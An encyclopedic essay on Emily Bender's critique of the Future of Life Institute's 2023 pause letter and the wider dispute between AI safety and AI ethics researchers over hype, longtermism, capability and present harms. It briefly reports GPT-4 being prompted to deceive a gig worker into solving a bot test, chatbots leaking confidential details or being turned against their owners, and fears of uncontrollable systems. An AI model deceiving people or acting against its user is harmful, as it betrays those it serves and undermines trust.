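# Emily Bender's "Policy makers: Please don't fall for the distractions of #AIhype" and the dispute over the 2023 AI pause letter

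## The pause letter and the case for it

"Policy makers: Please don't fall for the distractions of #AIhype" is an essay by Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. She wrote it in March 2023 in reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In the letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bender argued that the letter was itself hype and distracted lawmakers from harms AI systems were already doing. At the end of the month, she and three co-authors published a joint reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded.

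The systems in dispute are large language models, programs that engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict, and so produce, more text. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released its newest model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

Existential risk means the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Many people care about both, but the two are separate, since someone who cares only about people alive today also has reason to fear extinction. The AI safety research community, which includes FLI, studies catastrophic risk and how to keep advanced AI under control. Bender and her co-authors belong to the AI ethics community, which studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of systems already in use.

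### The text of the letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is barely two pages long without its signatories and notes. It opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society. FLI then quotes the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines it hosts on its own site, to argue that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth and that people should plan for it with matching care. FLI wrote that nobody was planning on that scale and that the labs were instead in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control.

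Next comes a claim about capability. Current systems, in FLI's words, are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", so people have to decide now what they want from machines. FLI puts the decision as four questions:

- whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and falsehood
- whether to automate all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"
- whether to develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber, outsmart and replace people
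- whether to risk losing control of civilization

FLI did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide whether to risk propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds or loss of control. The first two were already worries about GPT-4 in March 2023, while the last two concern systems that did not exist then. In the letter, the phrase "existential risk" appears only in the titles of works in the footnotes, and the word "longtermism" does not appear.

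FLI then argues that developers should build a powerful system only when they are confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable, and that the larger the possible effects, the stronger their grounds for confidence must be. Under this rule, a pause is justified if the labs cannot show that GPT-4's successors would be safe, even if nobody can prove they would be dangerous.

To argue that the pause should start now, FLI quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task. OpenAI wrote that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training, and for the leading projects to agree to limit how fast they add computing power. FLI responded, "That point is now."

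The letter calls on all labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and if the labs cannot arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to ensure that any system meeting them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites the OECD's AI Principles as precedent for this standard, but those principles only rule out "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker requirement.

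Work on existing systems could go on, and FLI wanted more of it, to make them more accurate, interpretable and robust. Developers and policymakers were meanwhile to speed up AI governance, which should include at least:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and provenance systems, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
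- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical AI safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

Several of these (liability, auditing, watermarking) would apply to chatbots already on the market as much as to future systems. The letter closes with the hope of a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it already has. FLI adds that people have held back other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning and gain-of-function research.

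### Why a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted on 31 March, explains more clearly than the letter why FLI wanted a pause as well as regulation. FLI believed that the labs would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training larger models. A lab that stopped alone would lose ground to its rivals and make nobody much safer, because the rivals would carry on, whereas a public pause by all the labs at once would let each keep its position. FLI therefore insisted that the pause be verifiable and include all key actors, with a government moratorium as the fallback.

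FLI complained that the labs in this race did not know what they were about to build. It called the new systems "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning that nobody can read their inner workings and that they gain abilities nobody designed in. Outside oversight was also inadequate. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded the Mila institute in Montreal and signed the letter, wanted time for society to build guardrails and for auditors to learn how to check such systems. He did not think six months would be enough, but told a press conference, "We have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. FLI also expected the governance work to take longer than the pause, and hoped the pause would build political will for it. Its model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments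 with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

The proposal had obvious gaps. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that FLI had not defined a model's "power" or said how to verify a pause. FLI later suggested using the total computation in a training run as the measure and halting runs above some threshold, but gave no figure. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his work in deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He thought that only governments could enforce it, and that letting them halt technologies they did not understand would be bad for competition and innovation. He also expected good uses of AI in education, healthcare and food.

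Ng had a point about enforcement, and the voluntary pause did not happen. Six months after the letter, the physicist Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the companies to stop, and that their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". The companies' failure to pause fits FLI's account of the race, but it is equally consistent with their executives not accepting the letter's premises.

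### Who signed

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and the count on FLI's site has since risen to 31,810. The signatories include Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and several researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Nobody from OpenAI had signed when Vice published *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* within days of the letter's release.

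Some signatories had reservations from the start. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed and then wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the letter was imperfect but right in spirit.

Musk's part in the letter raised suspicion because he had co-founded OpenAI and broken with it in 2018. The Musk Foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Tegmark denied that the campaign was a way to slow a competitor. He said Musk had no role in drafting the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

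Several of the earliest signatures were fake. Vice reported that people had impersonated OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Pirate Wires, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, quoted FLI's Anthony Aguirre confirming that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake. FLI said that someone had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and that pranksters or people with worse motives got to the list before FLI was ready. The early counts are also unreliable. Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March, and Vice reported more than 30,000 in the same week. FLI had stopped displaying new names while it checked them, which probably explains much of the gap.

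### The footnotes

FLI cites twelve works to support the statement that "extensive research" shows profound risks. The list is alphabetical and begins with the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and others. Most of the other works concern the control of advanced AI. They include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and books by Russell and Tegmark, who were both involved in the letter. A few are closer to Bender's interests, such as a survey of the ethical and social risks of language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. FLI also cites press interviews with Altman and with DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to show that the labs acknowledge the risks.

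The letter cites two sources for its capability claim: "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on early experiments with GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, and OpenAI's technical report on the model. Neither was much more than a week old on the letter's date, so other researchers had had little time to check them, and OpenAI was selling the model its report described. The sentence that gives the strongest reason for a pause, about an out-of-control race and uncontrollable minds, has no footnote.

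Tegmark told Reuters that when FLI cites people, it claims only that they endorse the sentence citing them, not the whole letter. The first work on the list probably doesn't meet even that modest standard.

### Stochastic Parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. The models had grown fast, from 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in Google's BERT in 2019 to 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and about 1.6 trillion in Google's Switch-C by early 2021.

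Some of the harms are environmental. The paper cites an estimate that one especially energy-intensive training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. The people climate change affects first are also among the least likely to benefit from an English language model.

Another concern is skewed training text. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Cleaning the data can make the skew worse. A filter that drops every page containing a word from a list of obscenities will also drop pages where LGBTQ people write about their own lives. Bender and her co-authors wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document, because nobody can be held accountable for a dataset whose contents are unknown.

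The title comes from Bender and colleagues' view of what a language model does. They argue that its training data contain the form of language but none of the meaning, so the model strings words together by the statistics of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning", like a parrot with a random element. People supply the meaning themselves because they are used to text that somebody meant. Bender and colleagues trace several harms to this habit. Readers absorb stereotypes from fluent text, and extremists could fill recruitment forums with invented supporters. In a real case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The paper also describes harm to research, where effort goes into beating tests of language understanding with systems that, in the researchers' view, understand nothing.

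Like FLI, Bender and her co-authors objected to a rush towards ever larger models, and they had raised the idea of watermarking synthetic text two years before the letter did. But the danger they described comes from systems without understanding and from people who credit them with it. Their argument doesn't depend on a machine that rivals human intelligence. The paper is therefore a reasonably good source for the case for slowing down, but poor support for the sentence FLI cited it for, as Bender complained at once.

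The paper had also led to a dispute between its authors and Google, where Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the AI ethics team. Fortune (2020) reported that both sides agree that Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper in 2020. Gebru said that Google then fired her over a message in which she accused it of paying lip service to diversity. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), Dean told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research and that its authors had allowed one day for internal review. The draft had 128 references, however, and another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said that reviewers had checked his own submissions only for sensitive material.

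Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of removing confidential documents and colleagues' private data. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, also reported her account that she had used software to search emails for signs of discrimination against Gebru. The published paper lists four names, the last "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and includes a note that an employer had required some of its seven authors to remove their names. Bender (2022) later named all seven, including Mitchell, in her lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

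### March 2023

Bender's essay appeared between the letter's release and the end of the month.

- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **22 March:** FLI's official date for the pause letter.
- **28 March:** The letter becomes public, with false names on it.
- **29 March:** The count of signatories passes 1,100. Bengio and Tegmark hold a press conference. By now Bender has criticised the letter on Twitter.
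- **31 March:** FLI posts its answers to questions about the letter. DAIR publishes the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

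## What Bender and the DAIR statement argued

Bender criticised the pause letter point by point on Twitter on 29 March 2023, then turned the thread into her essay. Georg Rehm, a language technology researcher, recommended the essay on a web standards mailing list as the "essence" of the thread. Reporters mostly quoted the thread, so this section relies on press accounts for the essay's argument. In the Mail & Guardian, Bender calls the letter a "hot mess" that is "just dripping with AI hype".

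### Bender's objections

Bender mocked FLI's claim that AI systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" (Meyer, 2023, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*). She accused the letter's writers of "unhinged A.I. hype, helping those building this stuff sell it". By AI hype she means claims that overstate what automated systems are or can do, and so help to sell them. A warning can do this too. If an alarmed scientist tells a hospital manager that chatbots will soon match people at general tasks, the manager hears that the product is dangerous, but also that it works, from someone with nothing to sell. FLI relied partly on OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, so it was passing on a company's account of its product under the names of people who wanted to restrain that company.

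On 7 April, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed the letter on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2023). They called the letter "criti-hype heavy", meaning that it criticised AI while repeating the exaggerations of those selling it, and advised listeners to "check the citations".

FLI also wrote that the labs were racing to develop "digital minds" that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. Bender agreed that the labs were racing, but she wrote that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'" and that no one was in the process of doing so, as Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported. If she was right, FLI had no reason to ask whether nonhuman minds might replace people, and the real problem was a group of companies rushing products to market.

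FLI had a partial answer to this objection, having written in 2022 that the danger lay in AI's "competence" and not in any malice or consciousness (quoted in Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried*, 2023). A powerful system that nobody can control is a problem whether or not it has a mind. Still, Bender had good reason to object to the phrase "digital minds", which FLI chose for a letter to the public.

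Bender's third objection was to the "extensive research" that FLI invoked in the letter's first sentence. She replied that the risks had never been about AI being "too powerful". The risks she listed, as quoted in Popular Science, were the "concentration of power in the hands of people", the entrenching of oppression, harm to the information ecosystem, and harm to the natural ecosystem through wasteful energy use.

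Meyer reported that Bender did accept some of the letter's proposals. She advised policymakers to focus on how people use technology to "concentrate and wield power". FLI's proposed pause covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which few companies could attempt. A law that followed Bender's advice would also cover a small, crude system if an employer or a police force used it against people who had no way to object. The translation error that led to a Palestinian man's arrest, one of the cases in the Stochastic Parrots paper, involved a system much less powerful than GPT-4. FLI cared about power too and objected to "unelected tech leaders" making decisions about AI, but its pause would have left those leaders' existing products on the market.

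### The complaint about the citation

On 30 March, Gebru objected to how FLI's letter cited her own paper. In a tweet that ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research* reproduces, she wrote that one of the paper's main points is that one of the biggest harms of language models comes from "CLAIMING" that they have "human-competitive intelligence". She added that the people who wrote the letter "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper".

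The paper supports much of this. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that understanding the limits of language models helps to "reduce hype which can mislead the public and researchers themselves". They argued that when a model does well on a test of understanding, "no actual language understanding is taking place". They cited other researchers who had removed accidental clues from the test data and found that the models had been relying on them. They also warned that applications designed to mimic people convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms".

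Gebru's summary goes somewhat further than the paper. In their conclusion, she and her co-authors list environmental damage, financial costs, wasted research effort, and the harm done when people mistake a model's output for the words of someone accountable. Exaggerated claims contribute to the last two, but the list does not include them as a harm in themselves. Other dangers in the paper do not depend on exaggeration. For example, an attacker can extract personal details that a large model has memorised, however modestly the model's maker describes it.

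The footnote's position means that FLI cited the paper only for the risks of systems with "human-competitive intelligence", not as evidence that such systems exist. The citation would have been fair if the sentence had begun "Large language models can pose profound risks", but the paper does not discuss systems with human-competitive intelligence. The citation was therefore misleading, though "the opposite" is a little strong, since both texts warn of serious risks.

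Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI also cited, had a similar complaint. The cited paper, which she co-wrote, was about how existing AI could worsen existential risks such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work FLI cited too, stood by the letter. He thought it sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

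Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that by "treating a lot of questionable ideas as a given" in the letter, FLI was asserting priorities that benefited its own supporters. She said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

### The DAIR statement

On 31 March, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major replied together. They argue that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", as DAIR summarises the statement. According to PC Gamer, they name three groups of harm:

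- the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", from which a few companies profit
- an explosion of synthetic media, which reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the information ecosystem
- the concentration of power in a few people's hands, which makes social inequality worse

The emphasis on workers reflects events since 2021. In VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of Stochastic Parrots remain, say researchers*, one of the paper's authors admits she had not foreseen how many people would have to moderate toxic text. Energy use is not among the three, although it was a main concern in the paper and part of Bender's list on Twitter.

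Gebru and her co-authors endorse the letter's call for "provenance and watermarking systems". They point out that they had proposed the idea in 2021, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. In the 2021 paper, they had only asked whether developers could build models whose synthetic text carried a detectable mark. McMillan-Major told VentureBeat that this was "still something we need to work on". The four authors complain, however, that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow such proposals and steer the debate towards imagined digital minds.

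Their best argument is that exaggerating what a system can do, or describing it in human terms, leads people to believe in "a sentient being behind the synthetic media", according to a passage that Axbom quotes. Users then trust ChatGPT's output too readily. People also blame the wrong party, because a machine that seems to act for itself also seems responsible for what happens. The authors write that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

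FLI's letter, for example, asked for "liability for AI-caused harm" and for institutions to cope with the disruptions "that AI will cause", and neither phrase mentions a company. But FLI clearly wanted someone to be liable, and since nobody can sue a language model, it wanted laws that apply to the companies, as the DAIR authors did. The difference in wording would matter more if a company pleaded that its system had behaved unpredictably. FLI's description of black boxes that nobody can control could support that excuse, whereas the DAIR authors would reply that the company chose to release the system.

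The four authors also reject the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever the labs build. They refuse "to adjust to the priorities of a few privileged individuals" and want "machines that work for us". The race towards larger models, they write, is not a "preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They attribute it to decisions companies make for profit. This argument, which does not appear in press accounts of Bender's essay, also counts against the pause itself, because a six-month halt would slow the race but leave the same companies to choose its direction afterwards.

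The DAIR statement agrees that "it is indeed time to act", and calls for regulation that focuses on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Lawmakers could apply each of these demands to ChatGPT immediately, while the pause would have affected only its successors. On transparency, Bender had already said in VentureBeat that the public should know how much the source of training data matters. OpenAI was then saying that it kept its data secret for safety reasons.

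### Longtermism and the signatories

Bender and the DAIR authors also distrusted the letter because it came from FLI. Meyer reported that Bender and the German technology critic Jürgen Geuter found the call suspicious because FLI espouses longtermism. The DAIR authors call longtermism "a dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of AI systems, according to The Servitor's *AI Ethics and Actions Beyond the Hype*. They associate FLI with a vision in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonise space and create "trillions of digital people". Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, told Popular Science that longtermists had helped start the race they now feared. In Torres's account, they promoted artificial general intelligence as "this messianic thing", billionaires believed them, and companies began trying to build it.

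Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked the letter's early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred who had public addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person, while others filled in online forms. The interviewees reviewed and approved their portrayal in the paper.

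Struckman and Kupiec found almost no signatories who had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A few shared FLI's focus on existential risk, but many were far more worried about existing problems. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many tech leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

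Several signatories shared the DAIR authors' worries. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry that content moderators in Kenya earned a tiny fraction of an average Meta employee's pay and got no psychological support. Others feared misinformation or the growing power of a few companies. In a shorter version for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that all the interviewees thought the rapid development and deployment of advanced AI was inappropriate and potentially very dangerous.

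The study was coursework, with a small sample skewed towards MIT. Most of the interviews took place in April and May, when signatories had probably heard the criticism and may have played down any fear of extinction. A bigger problem for testing Bender's suspicion is that Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signatories, not the FLI staff who wrote the letter. The study is decent evidence that many people signed for reasons unrelated to longtermism, but it provides little evidence of FLI's own motives. It may even help Bender's case, because experts who worried about present harms signed a letter with other priorities, and lawmakers saw their names on it without seeing their reservations.

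Even if FLI's motives were longtermist, that would not make the letter false. A longtermist can be right that companies will be unable to control their next models, and the way to find out is to look at the evidence. Mitchell's work for a company that distributes AI models is likewise no reason to dismiss her points.

Motives affect priorities. Suppose a policy lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the policy saves about 8,000 lives on average. If a trillion future people also count, it saves about a million and would outrank many efforts against present harms. A lawmaker who rejects the second calculation has good reason to ask whether FLI's ranking of risks depends on it.

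Concern about extinction does not have to depend on longtermism. James Koppel, a signatory whose main worry was extinction, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. At that level of risk, longtermism adds little to the case for caution, and the real disagreement is over whether the risk is anywhere near 1%. The Future of Life Institute denied that it was neglecting present harms. In its FAQs of 31 March, it called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning" and said that work on present and future risks was not mutually exclusive.

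### Kapoor and Narayanan's critique

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar case the same week without mentioning longtermism. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they argue that FLI's questions about propaganda, jobs and control each leave out a problem that is already hurting people.

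They thought FLI was wrong to worry most about deliberate propaganda. They argued that disinformation is easy to write but hard to spread. They had seen no prominent cases, although models good enough to write it had been available for some time. They were more worried about ordinary users who trust a tool that produces plausible text. The news site CNET, for example, had used such a tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41.

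Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that GPT-4's results in exams designed for people revealed much about its usefulness at work. They expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies. Companies had already built image generators from artists' work without paying or crediting the artists, and people who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. They argued that a pause would help none of these people, and suggested that a tax on AI companies to fund the arts might help.

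They accepted that people should think about AI's long-term impact, but considered security more urgent than loss of control. Users had already got confidential details out of almost every chatbot, and hackers could use an AI assistant against its owner or to spread worms across the internet.

Like Bender, they thought the letter would help the companies it was meant to restrain, partly by encouraging secrecy. If the public fears misuse, a company has a good excuse to keep its models closed, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4, which makes it harder for outside researchers to fix security problems.

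Kapoor and Narayanan wanted governments to rely on product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool. They thought it futile to contain AI as governments contain nuclear weapons, because many people knew how to build language models and the cost was falling fast. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA, in the same class as GPT-3, could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. This is a strong argument against withdrawing models already in circulation, but a weaker one against the pause, which concerned only models that very few companies could train.

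They did share Bender's distraction argument. According to Techdirt, Narayanan called the long-term concerns "valid" but said that people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. But the rest of their critique doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Readers can check the errors at CNET or the leaks from chatbots without knowing anything about FLI's philosophy, so the critique is easier to test than the charge of longtermism.

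Some critics of the March letter objected to it for reasons other than neglect of AI's current problems. Meyer's survey of the reaction on 30 March includes a chief executive who thought it impractical to tell an industry to stop making money, an investor who was sure that China would not stop, and Andrew Ng, who objected to government intervention. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) therefore exaggerates, at least about the March letter, when it claims that virtually all critics of that letter and a later one from the Center for AI Safety faulted them for neglecting current problems.

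## Did the letter exaggerate AI, and do such warnings crowd out present harms?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the charge of hype in its FAQs of 31 March 2023. It wrote that current systems were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks" and that no natural law ruled out AI that could match the best people at almost anything. FLI conceded that it might be wrong, but argued that people who still thought such AI was hype had reason to worry anyway, because existing systems could help malicious users and mislead ordinary ones. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a drug-design model could also design new biochemical weapons. OpenAI had documented how people could prompt GPT-4 into tricking a gig worker into solving a test that keeps bots off websites. The press had also just reported a suicide that followed a conversation with a chatbot.

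None of these examples depends on a machine having a mind. Bender's complaint about exaggeration covers how much the systems can do, whether they are "digital minds", and who is responsible for what they do. She could be wrong about one of these and right about the others.

### What the systems can do

Bender had a fair case in March 2023 that the letter exaggerated AI's abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The tasks are largely software work. Two years after the pause letter, the horizon was still only about an hour, so "human-competitive at general tasks" was a generous description of GPT-4.

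The description is much less generous now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the 27-hour figure were too long by that much, the horizon would be about 12 hours, which is still far longer than GPT-4's.

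Bender remained sceptical. In September 2026 she and Gebru argued in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the AI companies' recent mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Whatever the earlier results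 were worth, this one was new, and the doubts about capability are now out of date.

AI models are less reliable than their scores on a single try suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Part of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it makes the models look worse than they would on easy questions in general. But a business that runs a model thousands of times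 a day will still see errors every day. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, shows similar weaknesses.

Models also do worse where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised the pause letter in 2023, was not surprised. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on AI at work inside each company. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

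These gaps support Bender's older worry that people trust fluent machines too readily. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but also miscount the mugs in a photograph probably leads to more misplaced trust than one that fails at both.

### Whether they are minds

Lean's checkers accept a proof if every step follows, whether or not its author understood anything. METR and Google's researchers likewise score answers without testing whether the system understood them. So the evidence from 2026 offers little direct support for FLI's phrase "digital minds", and Bender has not softened her view.

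Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, revisits the grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, in which John McCarthy and colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. She calls the idea that learning and intelligence are computable an "unfounded assumption". She also argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term from the start, because it lumps together translation software, chess programs, chatbots and other systems as if they were one technology.

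If "intelligence" means the ability to solve hard problems, the assumption looks far better founded after November 2026 than before, but if it means understanding or experience, no test score settles the question. Still, the Stochastic Parrots paper's point about accidental clues in test data is weaker now, because it is hard to see what clue could have led to a proof that nobody had written before.

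### Who is responsible

In their 2026 article, Gebru and Bender also object to talk of "runaway models" because, as the DAIR statement argued, it shifts blame from companies to products. A Turkish version, Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), says the word "superintelligence" does the same and also markets the software as superhuman.

Better models, if anything, strengthen this argument, because a company's decision to release a product matters more when the product can do more. FLI's fear of uncontrollable systems is also compatible with Bender's demand that companies answer for them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Under such a law, developers could not use a model's unpredictable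 behaviour as an excuse.

Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype is a problem because it helps the industry concentrate power, spread its products and escape democratic control, "not because it misdescribes AI". If Green is right, even a true warning could count as hype, so no evidence about AI's capabilities could clear FLI. But the accusation would then no longer be one of exaggeration, and critics would have to show that such warnings strengthen the industry or draw lawmakers away from other problems.

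### The distraction argument

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) denied that it was neglecting present harms. As evidence, it said in its FAQs that it had supported the EU's AI Act, arms control for autonomous weapons, and the US Federal Trade Commission's action on misleading claims about AI. That is decent evidence of FLI's own concerns, but the distraction argument is about how its warnings affect other people.

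In a June 2023 editorial, Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They thought the image of an all-powerful machine suited tech firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes these lines and replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

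Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real chance at about one in 100. Price suggests that the risk from a technology that might kill everyone should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly one in 10 million. One objection is that people could then block any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts this in general, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

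Price is right that Nature's editors could not have known enough to dismiss the danger so confidently. But that does not settle how lawmakers should divide their time, and Price does not examine whether talk of extinction had weakened regulation.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, do examine it. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at FLI, which is a reason to check their choice of examples with some care. They reconstruct the argument from the Nature editorial and similar pieces. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

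- hype about AI and investment in it increase
- tech executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks
- political leaders focus their proposals for laws on future AI

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

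Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues know of no evidence that warnings caused this, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. That is plausible for 2023, but it does not address Émile P. Torres's claim that longtermists had helped start the AI race years earlier by talking up artificial general intelligence.

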